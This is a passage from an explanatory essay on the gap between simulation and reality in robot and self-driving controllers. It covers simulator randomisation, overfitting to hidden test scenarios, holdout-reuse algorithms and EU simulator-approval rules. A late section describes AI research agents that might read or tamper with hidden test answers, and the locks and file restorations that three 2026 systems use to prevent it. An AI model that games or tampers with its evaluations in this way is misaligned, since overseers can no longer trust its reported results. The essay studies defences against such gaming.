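A team with access to the real machine could train the controller further on it instead of adjusting the simulator. In the same experiment, further training in the "real" environment also reduced the gap. Anand and colleagues give two reasons to adjust the simulator anyway: it may have only a few settings to change, while a neural network has far more numbers, and a corrected simulator remains available for further training. Their method still needs real trials in every round, finds only the best settings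 near its starting point, and can't supply physics that the simulator lacks.

### Varying the simulator

The case for variation is based on the assumption that a simulator will always have some errors. If its quirks change from run to run, a behaviour that relies on one of them will fail in many runs, so only behaviour that works across versions gets a high average score.

Suppose ordinary walking scores 70 in every version of a simulator, while a trick that uses a collision bug scores 95 in versions with the bug and 40 in the rest. In a single simulator with the bug, training will favour the trick. Across many versions, the trick averages 40 + 55p, where p is the share of versions that have the bug, so walking has the higher average as long as p is below about 55%. If every version has the bug, training will still favour the trick, however much the versions differ in other ways.

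In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey reported an early test of random variation. They used measurements to build a detailed simulator of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors. In this simulator they evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or seek light, with different amounts of random noise, and then loaded the networks onto the real robot. The robot's behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, which looks back on this and similar work, also concludes that a closer match to real conditions gives better results.

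In these experiments, adding noise was still a way to make the simulator more faithful. Real sensors are noisy, so a simulator without noise models them inaccurately. Too much noise is also inaccurate, and a controller can exploit it, for example by relying on random jolts to free it from a corner.

Jakobi's 1997 article proposed another use for noise, which was to vary the filler in a simulation so much from trial to trial that no controller could use it. The real features should also vary, but only slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate small errors in them. With both kinds of variation, the simulator could be crude and fast. In one experiment, a Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor with a lamp on one side and then turn towards that side at a T-junction. Controllers developed in a very simple simulation of this task worked on the real robot.

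Domain randomisation applies the same idea to modern neural networks. Before each simulated run, a program draws new values for settings such as mass, friction, delay, sensor noise, texture and lighting. The trained network can then work in the real world if the real world resembles one more of these versions. Muratore and colleagues mention a drone that learned to fly from camera images in simulated scenes with random appearances, then flew in the real world without having trained on any real images. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the technique with some of robotics' best-known successes, including four-legged walking and the drone racing mentioned earlier. These projects also used system identification, so they don't show what randomisation can achieve alone.

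Random variation can also stop a program from memorising a test. A classic Atari game has no randomness, so the same commands from the same starting point always produce the same game. A program can therefore score well by repeating a fixed sequence of commands without looking at the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Marlos Machado and colleagues recommended giving the game a 25% chance, at each step, of ignoring the new command and repeating the previous one. If a memorised sequence contains 20 changes of command, all 20 will take effect on time in only about 0.3% of games. A player that watches the screen can correct for a late command. Machado and colleagues tested a program that searched for good fixed sequences, and its scores dropped sharply once actions could repeat.

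### When to stop training

Randomisation raises the question of how many versions are enough. A controller that trains in ten simulators can overfit to those ten, much as it could to one. Muratore and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called SPOTA, which uses an estimate related to the simulation optimisation bias to decide when to stop:

1. Draw a set of simulators with random settings and train a controller in them. This is the candidate.
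2. Draw a fresh set of simulators. Starting from the candidate, train a rival in this new set. Do this several times, with a different set for each rival.
3. Run the candidate and each rival in the rival's own simulators, with the same starting positions and the same noise for both. Record how many more points the rival earns.
4. Average these margins and calculate a cautious upper limit for the average.
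5. If the upper limit is no higher than a chosen threshold, stop and keep the candidate. Otherwise, draw larger sets and start again.

Each rival has an advantage because it has trained in the simulators used for the comparison and the candidate hasn't. This extra training gains the rival little if the candidate has learned something that works across the whole range of simulators, but the rival will usually win by a wide margin if the candidate has overfitted to its own set.

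The algebra explains the connection with bias. With θ_c for the candidate and Ĵ_n(θ), as before, for the average reward in n random simulators, the margin is

Ĝ_n = max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) − Ĵ_n(θ_c)

On average, Ĝ_n = G + b. G is how far the candidate falls short of the best single controller for the whole range, and b is the simulation optimisation bias. Neither can be negative, so a small average margin means both are small. Because the bias tends to shrink as n grows, the algorithm draws larger sets each round.

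To find the upper limit, the algorithm repeatedly draws random samples from the recorded margins, with replacement, and averages each sample. The limit is 2Ḡ − Q_α, where Ḡ is the original average and Q_α is the value that a fraction α of the resampled averages fall below. If this limit is under the threshold, the candidate's true shortfall is also under it with a probability of roughly 1 − α. The derivation relies on each rival being the best possible controller for its set, which training can't guarantee. Sometimes a rival does worse than the candidate even on the rival's own set. The algorithm then looks for a better result among the other rivals and counts the margin as zero if it finds none.

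Muratore and colleagues tested the controllers on real hardware without further training. They ran 40 four-second trials for each controller on the tilting plate, starting the ball from eight positions, and 10 eight-second trials on the cart and pole. The controllers trained with randomisation succeeded in most cases, unlike the single-simulator controllers described earlier.

This is good evidence for randomisation on these two machines, but weaker evidence for the stopping rule. The team also tested EPOpt, an existing method that randomises the simulator without such a rule, and its controllers mostly succeeded too. The rule's main benefit is an estimate of how much performance a controller might lose in another version of the simulator. Producing this estimate takes a lot of computing, because every round trains several extra controllers only for comparison. The estimate also holds only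 if the real machine lies within the range of the randomised simulators, which simulation alone cannot confirm.

### Objections and replies

The main objection to fidelity is that it takes a lot of resources and is never complete. In Sims's simulator, halving the time step would have roughly halved the rate at which false energy built up, but doubled the computing. Other effects are hard to model with any amount of computing. As Aljalbout and colleagues point out, the torque that a motor can deliver depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Gears also wear, and joints heat up.

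Supporters of fidelity can reply that the simulator needs to be accurate only in situations the controller reaches, and that critic-guided data collection makes this feasible. This answers much of the objection, but training in the corrected simulator produces a different controller, which may reach new situations where the simulator is still wrong. Developers then have to collect more real data and correct the simulator again.

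Varying the simulator can make controllers too cautious. Suppose a racing car can be driven in two styles. The fast style scores 100 on a dry track and 0 on ice, and the careful style scores 80 on both. If a quarter of the simulated tracks are icy, the fast style averages 75, so training will favor the careful one. If the real track is always dry, the car then scores 20 points less than it could have. Muratore and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off in EPOpt, which did somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under hard ones such as low friction. EPOpt concentrates on the worst runs, so the effect should be weaker in methods that use a plain average.

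The extreme case is adversarial training, in which a second program learns to disturb the controller as much as possible. Muratore and colleagues warn that, without limits on the disturbances, the second program can always create situations the controller cannot handle, and then the controller learns nothing.

Developers can reduce timidity by using real recordings to rule out settings that never occur, which again involves system identification. They can also start with a narrow range and widen it only as the controller succeeds, as OpenAI did when it trained a robotic hand. Or they can train a controller to infer the current conditions from its recent experience, so that it can drive slowly on ice and fast on a dry track instead of compromising between the two. This seems the best answer when the controller has time to detect the conditions, but a car that meets ice in the middle of a bend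 may detect it too late.

The objection that variation can't cover an effect missing from every version is harder to answer. Muratore and colleagues found a larger reality gap on the cart and pole than on the tilting plate. They suspect the cause was effects between the rail and a badly worn plastic gear, which their simulator left out. Randomizing friction or mass would not have added those effects.

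Developers often add random pushes to stand in for effects the simulator leaves out. That works when the missing effect behaves roughly like a random push. A weakening battery doesn't, because it reduces power to the joints just when the robot is working hardest. A second simulator from a different team may reveal some omissions, but both teams may have left out the same effect.

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, address the case where no choice of settings makes the simulator match reality. They argue that exploring is often easier than solving a task. A robot needs precise movements to push a puck to a target, but it can find out how the puck slides just by hitting it in various ways. They therefore used the simulator to train a set of controllers to explore. These controllers collected data about the puck on a real robot arm, which then learned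 the task from that data. The arm succeeded in all six trials, whereas the standard method, which trains a controller for the task in simulation and transfers it to the robot, failed in all six. The simulator only had to be accurate enough to bring the arm into useful contact with the puck. However, the robot had to do part of its learning in the real world, which is slow and can damage the machine.

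## Third response: restrict access to the simulator that judges

Every simulator has some errors, however faithful or varied it is, and any set of test scenarios covers only a sample of what could happen. The judging simulator is the one whose results decide release, approval or ranking. If developers can run it as often as they like, they can overfit their system to its errors and to the sampled scenarios. A training algorithm that receives the simulator's scores as rewards can do the same.

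Restricting access means limiting what the people and programs that build a controller can learn from the simulator that judges it. It doesn't make the simulator more accurate.

### Levels of access

Suppose the judging simulator runs 500 hidden scenarios, and each ends in a pass or a fail. A developer could have any of these levels of access:

| Access | What it leaks |
|---|---|
| Source code and parameters | Every formula, setting and scenario. The developer can search for errors privately, and nobody can count the attempts. |
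| Unlimited runs, with the code hidden | The response to any behavior the developer cares to try, which is enough to train on. |
| A result for each scenario | Up to 500 bits per test, including which cases to fix. |
| A total score | At most 9 bits per test, since there are 501 possible totals. |
| Pass or fail overall | One bit per test. |
| Nothing until release | Nothing that can shape this version, though the result can shape the next one. |

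The number of tests matters as much as the number of bits each one reveals, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten thousand pass-or-fail verdicts can reveal more information than one full list of results, because a developer can keep a version right at the pass mark and see which small changes affect the verdict.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a simple argument for why fewer bits are safer. If a developer has received k bits in total, there are at most 2^k different histories of answers, and so at most 2^k versions that the developer might build next. For a version chosen without any feedback, the probability that its score on n independent scenarios exceeds its true pass rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²n). The probability that this happens to any of the possible next versions is therefore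 at most

2^k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 500 scenarios and no feedback, the probability that a version scores more than 10 points too high, for example 91% when the truth is 80%, is at most 0.0045%. After ten pass-or-fail verdicts there are 1,024 possible histories, and the limit rises to 4.6%. If the developers see one total score instead, the limit is 2.3%, but after two total scores the formula gives a number above 100% and no longer limits the probability. These are worst-case limits, and seeing two scores will rarely cause that much overfitting.

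### How leakage adds up

If a controller's true pass rate is 90%, its score on 500 independent scenarios has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. A single test therefore estimates the pass rate quite precisely.

Suppose a team submits 100 equally good versions whose errors are independent. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors above the average, or about 93.4%, which is 3.4 points too high. This is the selection bias described earlier, except that the luck comes from the choice of scenarios rather than the simulator's settings. The bias grows slowly with the number of versions. The best of ten scores about 2 points too high, and the best of 1,000 about 4.3.

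Real versions of one controller tend to fail the same scenarios, so their errors are not independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the bias halves to 1.7 points.

The calculation assumes that all 100 versions exist before the first test, but developers usually look at a score and then decide what to build next. Overfitting that builds up this way is called adaptive overfitting, and it can be much worse.

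Suppose some driving software has 60 settings. Changing any of them fixes as many situations on real roads as it breaks, so no combination is better than another. In the hidden test, each change affects a single, different scenario, which it is equally likely to fix or break. The team starts from a score of 90% and tries the changes one at a time. About 30 of them raise the score by 0.2 points each. If the team shipped the best of its 60 versions, the score would be only 0.2 points above the true pass rate. But the obvious next step is to combine all 30 changes, and that version scores 96% while its true pass rate is still 90%.

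*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit a list of yes-or-no answers and see what share is right. The attacker submits many random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote on every question. With k lists and n questions, the vote's score overstates its true accuracy by an amount that grows in proportion to √(k/n). If all entries are fixed in advance, the error grows only with √(log k / n). With 4,000 questions and 500 random lists, the best single list should score about 52%, while the majority vote should score about 58%. On new questions, either would get about half the answers right, because both are guesswork.

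A controller's developer has less freedom than this attacker, who can combine answers to separate questions at will. A change that fixes one scenario may break several others, so overfitting in a simulator will usually grow more slowly than √(k/n). But the attacker needs only total scores, so hiding the scenarios and the individual results doesn't prevent the attack.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a way to answer many questions about one hidden dataset without letting the answers give it away. They call the algorithm Thresholdout. Applied to a simulator, it needs a set of open scenarios, a set of hidden ones and a budget B. For each version that a developer submits, it works as follows:

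1. Calculate the pass rate on the open scenarios and on the hidden ones.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, report the open pass rate.
3. Otherwise, report the hidden pass rate with some random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold, so a developer can't work out the hidden score by making small changes to a version until it crosses the threshold.

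With a threshold of 2 points, a version that passes 94% of the open scenarios and 93% of the hidden ones will usually get the answer 94%, which tells the developer only that the score they already knew holds up. A version that scores 97% and 91% will get an answer near 91%, and the query uses one unit of budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. Here it limits how much an answer can depend on any one hidden scenario.

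The guarantee covers m questions, however the developer chooses them. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true pass rate, provided that the hidden set is large enough and the developer hasn't overfitted too often. Overfitting means submitting a version whose open score differs from its true pass rate by more than τ/2, and the guarantee lasts until this has happened B times. The number of hidden scenarios needed grows roughly as

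n ∝ B · ln(m/β) / τ²

The number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so honest questions are cheap and the overfitted versions use up the data.

The theorem's constants make the required number of hidden scenarios very large. If a team wants answers within 10 points for 100 questions, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 14 million. Bounds proved this way tend to be very conservative, and a smaller set may work well in practice. But a team that uses the algorithm with 500 scenarios is relying on the algorithm's general design, because the theorem gives no guarantee at that size.

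### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt get a cheaper guarantee by promising less. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls the idea behind it the leaderboard principle: researchers care only whether a new model beats the previous best. The judge therefore doesn't need to give an accurate score for every version, only for the best one so far. The Ladder does this with a fixed step size η:

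1. Run the new version on the hidden scenarios.
2. If its pass rate beats the published best by more than η, publish the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, repeat the published best.

Suppose the step is 2 points and the published best is 88%. A version that scores 89.4% gets the answer 88%, because it hasn't beaten the published best by more than 2 points. The next version scores 90.6% and gets the answer 90%.

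A score can climb by 2 points at most 50 times between 0 and 100%, and every other answer repeats an earlier one. The possible histories are therefore few enough for the counting argument above to work, even if the developer makes thousands of submissions. After k submissions, the error in the published best score is, with high probability, at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log k / n), so the Ladder is not far from the best possible.

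With a step of 5 points, testing 100 submissions with a total error of 10 points at 95% confidence requires about 40,000 scenarios. A fast simulator can run that many, though it is far more than 500.

The step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a variant that sets it from the data. This variant publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the old and updated versions on the same scenarios. For example, if an update fixes 12 of the 500 scenarios and breaks 4, the gain is 1.6 points and its standard error is 0.8, so the new score is published. If the update fixes 8 and breaks 6, the gain of 0.4 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.75, so the old score stays. Blum and Hardt describe this test as mainly a heuristic because it ignores the effects of repeated and adaptive testing.

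The Ladder keeps a separate history for each entrant, which is a weakness for simulators because entrants can pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that its method for keeping the error within ε needs a number of samples that grows with M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Five teams at one company that swap results count as five accounts.

The Ladder also hides failures. If the published best is 90% and an update scores 70%, the Ladder still reports 90%. This does no harm in a prize contest, because the earlier entry still stands. But a company about to release the update needs to know that it scored 70%. The Ladder therefore works for tracking progress during development, but the release decision needs a separate test of the version being released.

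### What the theorems assume

Both guarantees require the hidden examples to be drawn independently from one distribution, but simulator scenarios often are not. An engineer may write 25 basic situations, such as a car cutting in, and produce 20 variants of each by changing speeds and distances. A controller that handles one variant will probably handle most of the others. If results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 scenarios carry as much information as 48 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 1.3 points to 4.3.

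The theorems also assume that scores have fixed limits. Pass rates do, but a reward that includes a huge penalty for a rare crash may not, and a few runs can then dominate its average. Even with pass rates, a small hidden set can easily miss rare failures. A controller that passes all 500 independent scenarios could still fail about 0.6% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

The most important limitation of these algorithms is that they protect against overfitting to a sample of scenarios but not against overfitting to the simulator's physics. The "true pass rate" in the theorems is the rate over all possible scenarios in the same simulator. The hidden scenarios have the same physics errors as the open ones, so the reusable holdout can confirm that the two scores match even when both are too high.

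Simulators have an advantage over datasets because they can often generate 500 new scenarios for each test, while the owner of a photo collection can't easily obtain another 10,000 labeled photos for every entrant. A developer then has no fixed sample to tune against. Two scores from different samples are harder to compare, since their difference has a standard error of 1.9 points, but the judge can solve this by running the old and new versions on the same new scenarios. Developers can still learn patterns in how the program generates scenarios, such as never placing a pedestrian behind a bus. Generating new scenarios also doesn't help with those built from rare real events, since there may be only a few such events. Something like the reusable holdout is more useful for these scenarios.

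### How to run a restricted test

A separate simulator for judging can expose errors in the training simulator's physics, as long as the two don't share those errors. Singh's physics check on the walking robot's controllers is an example. But this protection weakens if engineers study each failure in the second simulator and adjust the controller until it passes, because they are then using both simulators for development.

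Limits on submissions slow this down. According to Blum and Hardt, the competition platform Kaggle limited how often entrants could submit and rounded their scores to five decimal places. The rounding gave little protection, because the majority-vote attack still works unless scores are rounded more coarsely than about 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. For 500 scenarios, that is 4.5 percentage points. Kaggle also kept part of its test data for a final ranking, so entrants got no feedback from it until the contest ended.

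Evaluators need a log of every run to interpret the results. Without one, nobody can tell whether a score of 93.4% came from a single test or was the best of 100. The log has to include informal runs and any runs used to choose between saved copies of a controller during training. It also helps if different people build the controller and choose the hidden scenarios. A casual remark such as "have another look at roundabouts" can give away more than a total score does.

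These rules assume that the developer can't open the test. An AI research agent is a language-model program that writes code and runs experiments by itself. Because it works with files, it may find the test's answers among them. Three systems from autumn 2026 deal with this in different ways. They mostly test machine-learning methods rather than cars or robots, but the access problem is the same.

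*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) presents Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 research tasks that AI agents made from published papers. In each task, an agent tries to beat the paper's method. It can test its work on a visible set of examples as often as its budget allows, but its workspace doesn't contain the hidden set. When the agent signals that it has finished, the system checks that all the required scores exist and makes the method's files read-only. It then loads the hidden evaluator from a clean copy and runs it. The agent therefore can't read the hidden test while developing its method, or change the method in response to a hidden score.

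Tests that crash are an exception. The agent first gets five turns to fix problems such as missing software, with its method still locked. If that fails, it gets three more turns in which it can edit the method, and the system flags these turns in the record. The hidden evaluator and data stay locked throughout. This compromise is sensible because a mismatched file format could otherwise ruin hours of work, but even an error message gives the agent some information about the test.

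Lu and colleagues also require each task to be approved by a verifier agent that took no part in building it, and the system saves every edit and job in a version history. However, the headline score averages the visible and hidden results, which weakens the scheme because half the score comes from examples that the agent was free to tune against.

*MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents more feedback. They work as a team, proposing solutions, receiving scores and updating themselves during a task. The evaluators run outside the agents' workspace, the agents cannot access the test answers, and the system restores the protected scoring files before each evaluation, which undoes any tampering. In the game tasks, the system also keeps the opponent's random choices separate from the candidate's code.

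Restricting access stops the agents from reading or rewriting the test, but they can still fit it. The evaluator scores every candidate, the agents learn from the scores, and the published result is the best held-out score within a fixed budget, averaged over three runs. The best-of-many calculation therefore applies here too, with the added effect of adaptation. In the control tasks, every candidate also faces the same five random seeds, though 6,400 simulated runs per evaluation should limit the effect of luck. All the competing methods had the same budget, so comparing them is fairer than taking their scores at face value. To get a clean estimate, Tang and colleagues could have run each final winner once on data that had played no part in the search.

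*LABFACTORY* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses separate machines for building and testing. An AI agent builds a program for a scientific task, such as recognizing signals in DNA, on a virtual machine. A separate host runs the program on hidden cases and compares its output with answers that never leave the host. Before the test, the host gives the cases new identifiers and shuffles the order of the input fields. A driving test could similarly rename and reorder its scenarios so that a controller can't recognize one by its number or position.

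The system records the agent's actions and tool use, the resources and attempts behind each result, and the finished program with its files. But the build machine has internet access, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that public data it downloads may overlap with the hidden cases. Restricting access to the evaluator doesn't prevent this overlap. For a task about how strongly drugs bind to proteins, the records don't establish that the test set was absent from the 5,311 training examples.

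### The case for open simulators

A serious drawback of secrecy is that outsiders may not notice when a closed simulator is wrong. Researchers found many of the errors in this account because they could examine the simulator. Singh could audit the walking robot's simulator because its developers had released it along with a recording. Openness also lets outsiders rerun a published result and check whether it depends on an unusual setting or a bug.

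Openness also makes competition fairer. A newcomer whose controller fails a secret test can't tell whether the controller or the simulator is at fault. An established company may have years of past results to compare, or former colleagues who help run the test. The problem is worse if a competitor owns the judging simulator. With open code, everyone can practise under the same conditions and challenge a bad result with evidence.

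The objection to openness is that a training algorithm can use it to find and exploit errors. A company also has little reason to report a bug that raises its score. Confidential audits partly address this, since a few outside experts can inspect a simulator without publishing it. The experts may find many of the errors, but audits don't give newcomers a place to practise, and the public has to trust the auditors.

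I think the case for openness is strongest for the simulator's code and weakest for the exact scenarios in the next test.

### An open simulator with hidden scenarios

A mixed scheme publishes the simulator and keeps only the test scenarios secret. The guarantees for the reusable holdout and the Ladder allow this, because they hold even if the developer knows exactly how the algorithm works. Only the hidden data and the random noise have to stay secret. A testing organization could proceed as follows:

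1. Publish the simulator, the scoring code and a set of practice scenarios.
2. Generate hidden scenarios of the same kind and difficulty, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, so that anyone can later confirm that they haven't changed.
3. Accept a finished controller from each developer, lock it, and run it on a machine with no outside connection.
4. Report only a rounded total score, and log every submission.
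5. After the round, publish the hidden scenarios for outsiders to check, and generate new ones for the next round.

The practice scenarios also help detect overfitting. A controller that scores 97% in practice and 88% on the hidden set has probably overfitted to the practice scenarios. This comparison works only if both sets are equally difficult, because every controller would score lower on a harder hidden set, whether or not it had overfitted. Lu and colleagues therefore instruct their task builders to match the difficulty of the two sets.

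Publishing each old scenario set gives developers the detailed results they need to fix failures, but with a delay. Someone also has to keep producing new scenarios, which may be too expensive to do often for rare events taken from real driving.

Under this scheme, a controller can still exploit the simulator's own errors, and comparing practice scores with hidden ones won't reveal it. This may be acceptable for a research contest, particularly if outsiders keep finding and fixing bugs. Before releasing a car, a company also needs evidence from tests on a real vehicle or from a separately built simulator that the car's developers can't train in.

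## Fourth response: qualify the simulator and control its releases

A simulator used for judging must represent the car accurately, even if developers can't train in it. The fourth response treats any simulator that supplies evidence as a measuring instrument. Engineers can ask the same questions about it as they would about a pressure gauge: what it is for, where it stops being accurate, which one produced the result, and who maintains it.

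The simulator's stated use might be to predict whether a particular car will stop in time for a pedestrian on a city street, and its known limits might be dry asphalt and speeds up to 60 km/h. It needs a version number because an update to the tyre model can change the simulated stopping distance even if the car's software hasn't changed. It also needs an owner, who decides whether a new version is good enough to use and is accountable when a simulated result turns out to be wrong. Without this information, someone reading the results couldn't tell that a pass on a dry street at 40 km/h is within the simulator's limits but a pass on a wet motorway at 110 km/h is not.

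A credibility assessment is a documented judgement of whether a simulator is fit for a stated use. It covers the simulator's accuracy, the people who run it, and how they manage it.

### NASA's standard

Much of the approach comes from NASA-STD-7009, the US space agency's standard for models and simulations. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its scoring scales for simulators from NASA documents, chiefly the standard's 2016 edition. This guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre helps carmakers and authorities apply the EU's rules on driverless vehicles, though its methods are voluntary.

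Under the NASA scheme, scrutiny depends on how much a decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The simulation's influence is "controlling" if there is no test data from the real system or a similar one, and no other simulation or analysis. It is "negligible" if there is ample data from the real system in its real environment. Harm ranges from negligible to catastrophic, which includes death. A grid combines influence and harm. A full credibility assessment is compulsory in the red cells, the technical authority decides in the yellow ones, and the green ones matter little. A simulator that provides the only evidence of how a car reacts to a child running into the road would need the full assessment.

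The scheme then scores separate aspects of the simulator from 0 to 4. For input data, a 0 means no or insufficient evidence, and a 4 means the team knows where all the data came from, can trace it to the real system, and has figures for its accuracy, precision and uncertainty. The scheme scores staff on a similar scale, from a science or engineering degree at level 1 to extensive experience with the particular simulator at level 4.

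Although the simulator's accuracy is what matters, Ciuffo and colleagues defend grading people and records because comparisons with reality cover only a limited range of situations, and real data for them is hard to get. Simulators also differ too much for a single set of accuracy thresholds to suit them all. Evidence about how a team built and ran a simulator gives some reason to trust it in situations where it hasn't been compared with reality. But this evidence is indirect, and a well-trained team with excellent records can still have the wrong tyre model.

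### What EU law requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the rules for type approval (official approval of a design before it goes on sale) of fully automated driving systems. Part 4 of its Annex III covers how to assess the credibility of "virtual toolchains", the simulation tools used to support approval. The assessment must end by defining an envelope, the range of conditions in which the simulator may serve as evidence.

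Part 4 begins with version control. For each release of the simulator, the manufacturer must describe what changed, identify the software and hardware, and record the internal review that accepted it. The manufacturer must also store every version that produced data for certification and be able to trace that data to its version. If a car then fails on the road in a way that its simulated tests ruled out, investigators can examine the version used in those tests rather than the company's current one.

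The manufacturer also has to document the data it used to set up and check the simulator, and show that this data covers what the simulator is meant to represent. Doing this for the simulators in Singh's robot audit would probably have revealed that the recording contained no falls.

The manufacturer then has to explain the simulator's assumptions and the limits they create, and justify how much difference between simulated and real results it will tolerate for the test's purpose. It also has to list the scenarios it used to validate the simulator, and choose enough of them to show that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios. No finite list can guarantee this, because training may take a controller into situations the list leaves out.

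### Checking the code, then the physics

The regulation separates verification, which means checking whether the program solves its own equations correctly, from validation, which means checking whether its results match the real world closely enough for the intended use.

For verification, the manufacturer has to test the code, estimate its numerical errors, and search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic. The twitching swimmers from 1994 show what such a check can find. In the earlier example of a part that swings ten times a second, halving the time step cuts the false energy gain from about fiftyfold to about sevenfold. The energy shouldn't grow, and a result that changes this much with the step size can't be trusted at either setting.

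But an engineer would have to think of testing fast twitches, because at one swing per second, halving the step only cuts the gain from about 4% to 2%, which is easy to miss. Although Part 4 doesn't require it, one way to carry out the wide search is to train controllers in the simulator and look at how the best ones get their scores. Training algorithms are good at finding inputs that engineers don't think of.

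Verification also includes a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers change the settings slightly to see which ones affect the result most and therefore need the most careful measurement. For example, a 10% drop in tyre grip lengthens a hard stop by about 11%, but a 10% change in the car's mass has much less effect because a heavier car also presses its tyres harder onto the road.

For validation, the manufacturer compares simulated and real values such as detection rates, positions over time or the moment when braking begins. The regulation doesn't set a numerical standard for how closely they must agree. The manufacturer chooses the measures and thresholds while analysing the simulator, and must then show that the simulator meets them. It may validate the sensor models, the vehicle model, the whole system or some combination of these. Validating only the parts is cheaper but riskier, because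 small errors can add up. A camera model that detects pedestrians slightly late and a brake model that responds slightly late may each be within tolerance, but the two delays together can cause a collision.

### Uncertainty and random events

Uncertain inputs can also make a simulator's result uncertain. Part 4 requires the manufacturer to estimate the uncertainty in the model's input data, settings and structure, carry it through the simulation, and add a safety margin where necessary.

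The stopping distance of a braking car gives a simple example:

d = v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed when braking starts and a is the deceleration. In a simulator that sets the deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, a car braking from 50 km/h stops in 13.8 metres and passes a test with an obstacle 14.5 metres away. If measurements only show that the deceleration is between 6.5 and 7.5, the stopping distance could be anything from 12.9 to 14.8 metres, and the real car might hit the obstacle. A manufacturer could allow for this by requiring the simulated car to stop at least a metre or so short of the obstacle.

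A formula isn't enough when many settings are uncertain. Ciuffo and colleagues describe the usual method, Monte Carlo simulation, which involves running the test many times with settings drawn at random from their possible ranges and examining the spread of the results. This resembles domain randomisation, but it is used to judge a result rather than to train a controller.

The regulation also calls for manufacturers to distinguish uncertainty they can reduce from uncertainty they can't. Better measurements would narrow the range for the brakes, but no measurement can establish exactly when the next pedestrian will step off a kerb. Uncertainty about the structure of the model is the hardest kind to estimate. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible, which helps unless they all leave out the same effect.

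If a simulator includes random events, the manufacturer must also describe how much its results vary and be able to rerun any simulation exactly. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so rerunning a simulation with its saved seed makes the same pedestrian appear at the same moment. Engineers need exact reruns to investigate a failure that occurred once in 10,000 runs.

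Exact reruns can also make overfitting easier. If developers always test with the same saved seeds, every version of the controller faces the same "random" events, and developers can tune the controller to those events, much as a fixed sequence of commands could beat an Atari game. Reusing saved seeds satisfies Part 4, but so does drawing new seeds for each judging run and saving them afterwards, which is safer.

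The manufacturer collects all this evidence in a "simulation handbook", which must accompany the corresponding release of the simulator and stay up to date for as long as the simulator is in use. The authority can audit the documents, run physical tests, or do both.

### Scoring a new release

Ciuffo and colleagues adapt a NASA scale for judging how far a new release departs from the previous one:

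| Score | Change in the simulator | Change in how people use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No or insufficient evidence | No or insufficient evidence |
| 1 | New simulator or major changes | Major difference |
| 2 | Moderate changes | Moderate changes |
| 3 | Minor changes | Minor changes |
| 4 | Nearly identical | Nearly identical |

The column on use is there because a simulator can become unreliable when its use changes, even if its code stays the same. For example, validating a simulator for parking does not show that it is reliable for motorways.

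The scale measures a simulator's continuity, not its accuracy. A simulator with the wrong tyre friction scores 4 if nobody changes it, and replacing the faulty tyre model may lower the score to 2 or even 1. The lower score is justified because earlier comparisons with reality may not apply to the new version. But a manufacturer that cared only about its score would delay corrections, so an assessor should read the score together with the validation results.

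The guide's section on managing simulators asks manufacturers to archive, track and control the releases that support certification, but its provisions "do not cover" releases for developing the driving system or for any other stage before certification. Companies change development simulators often, sometimes several times a day, and formal paperwork for every change would slow the work for little benefit. However, most of the tuning happens during development, so simulators outside the guide's release controls have already shaped the controller by the time it reaches certification. The release used for certification may also be nearly identical to the last development release.

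### The 2026 amendment

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change Part 4. In Annex III, it replaced only a diagram of distances at turnings and crossings and a paragraph on how a manufacturer's safety management extends to suppliers and other partners.

Most of the new text is an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require extra scenarios. Until now, fully automated vehicles have been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The Commission intends to lift that limit, starting with valet parking, so simulated evidence that once supported a few hundred cars may soon support a mass-market model.

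### The new UN rules

Countries set common vehicle rules through the United Nations under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, they adopt UN Regulations and recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, they adopt Global Technical Regulations, which each country then has to bring into its own law. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, both for automated driving, as AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reported.

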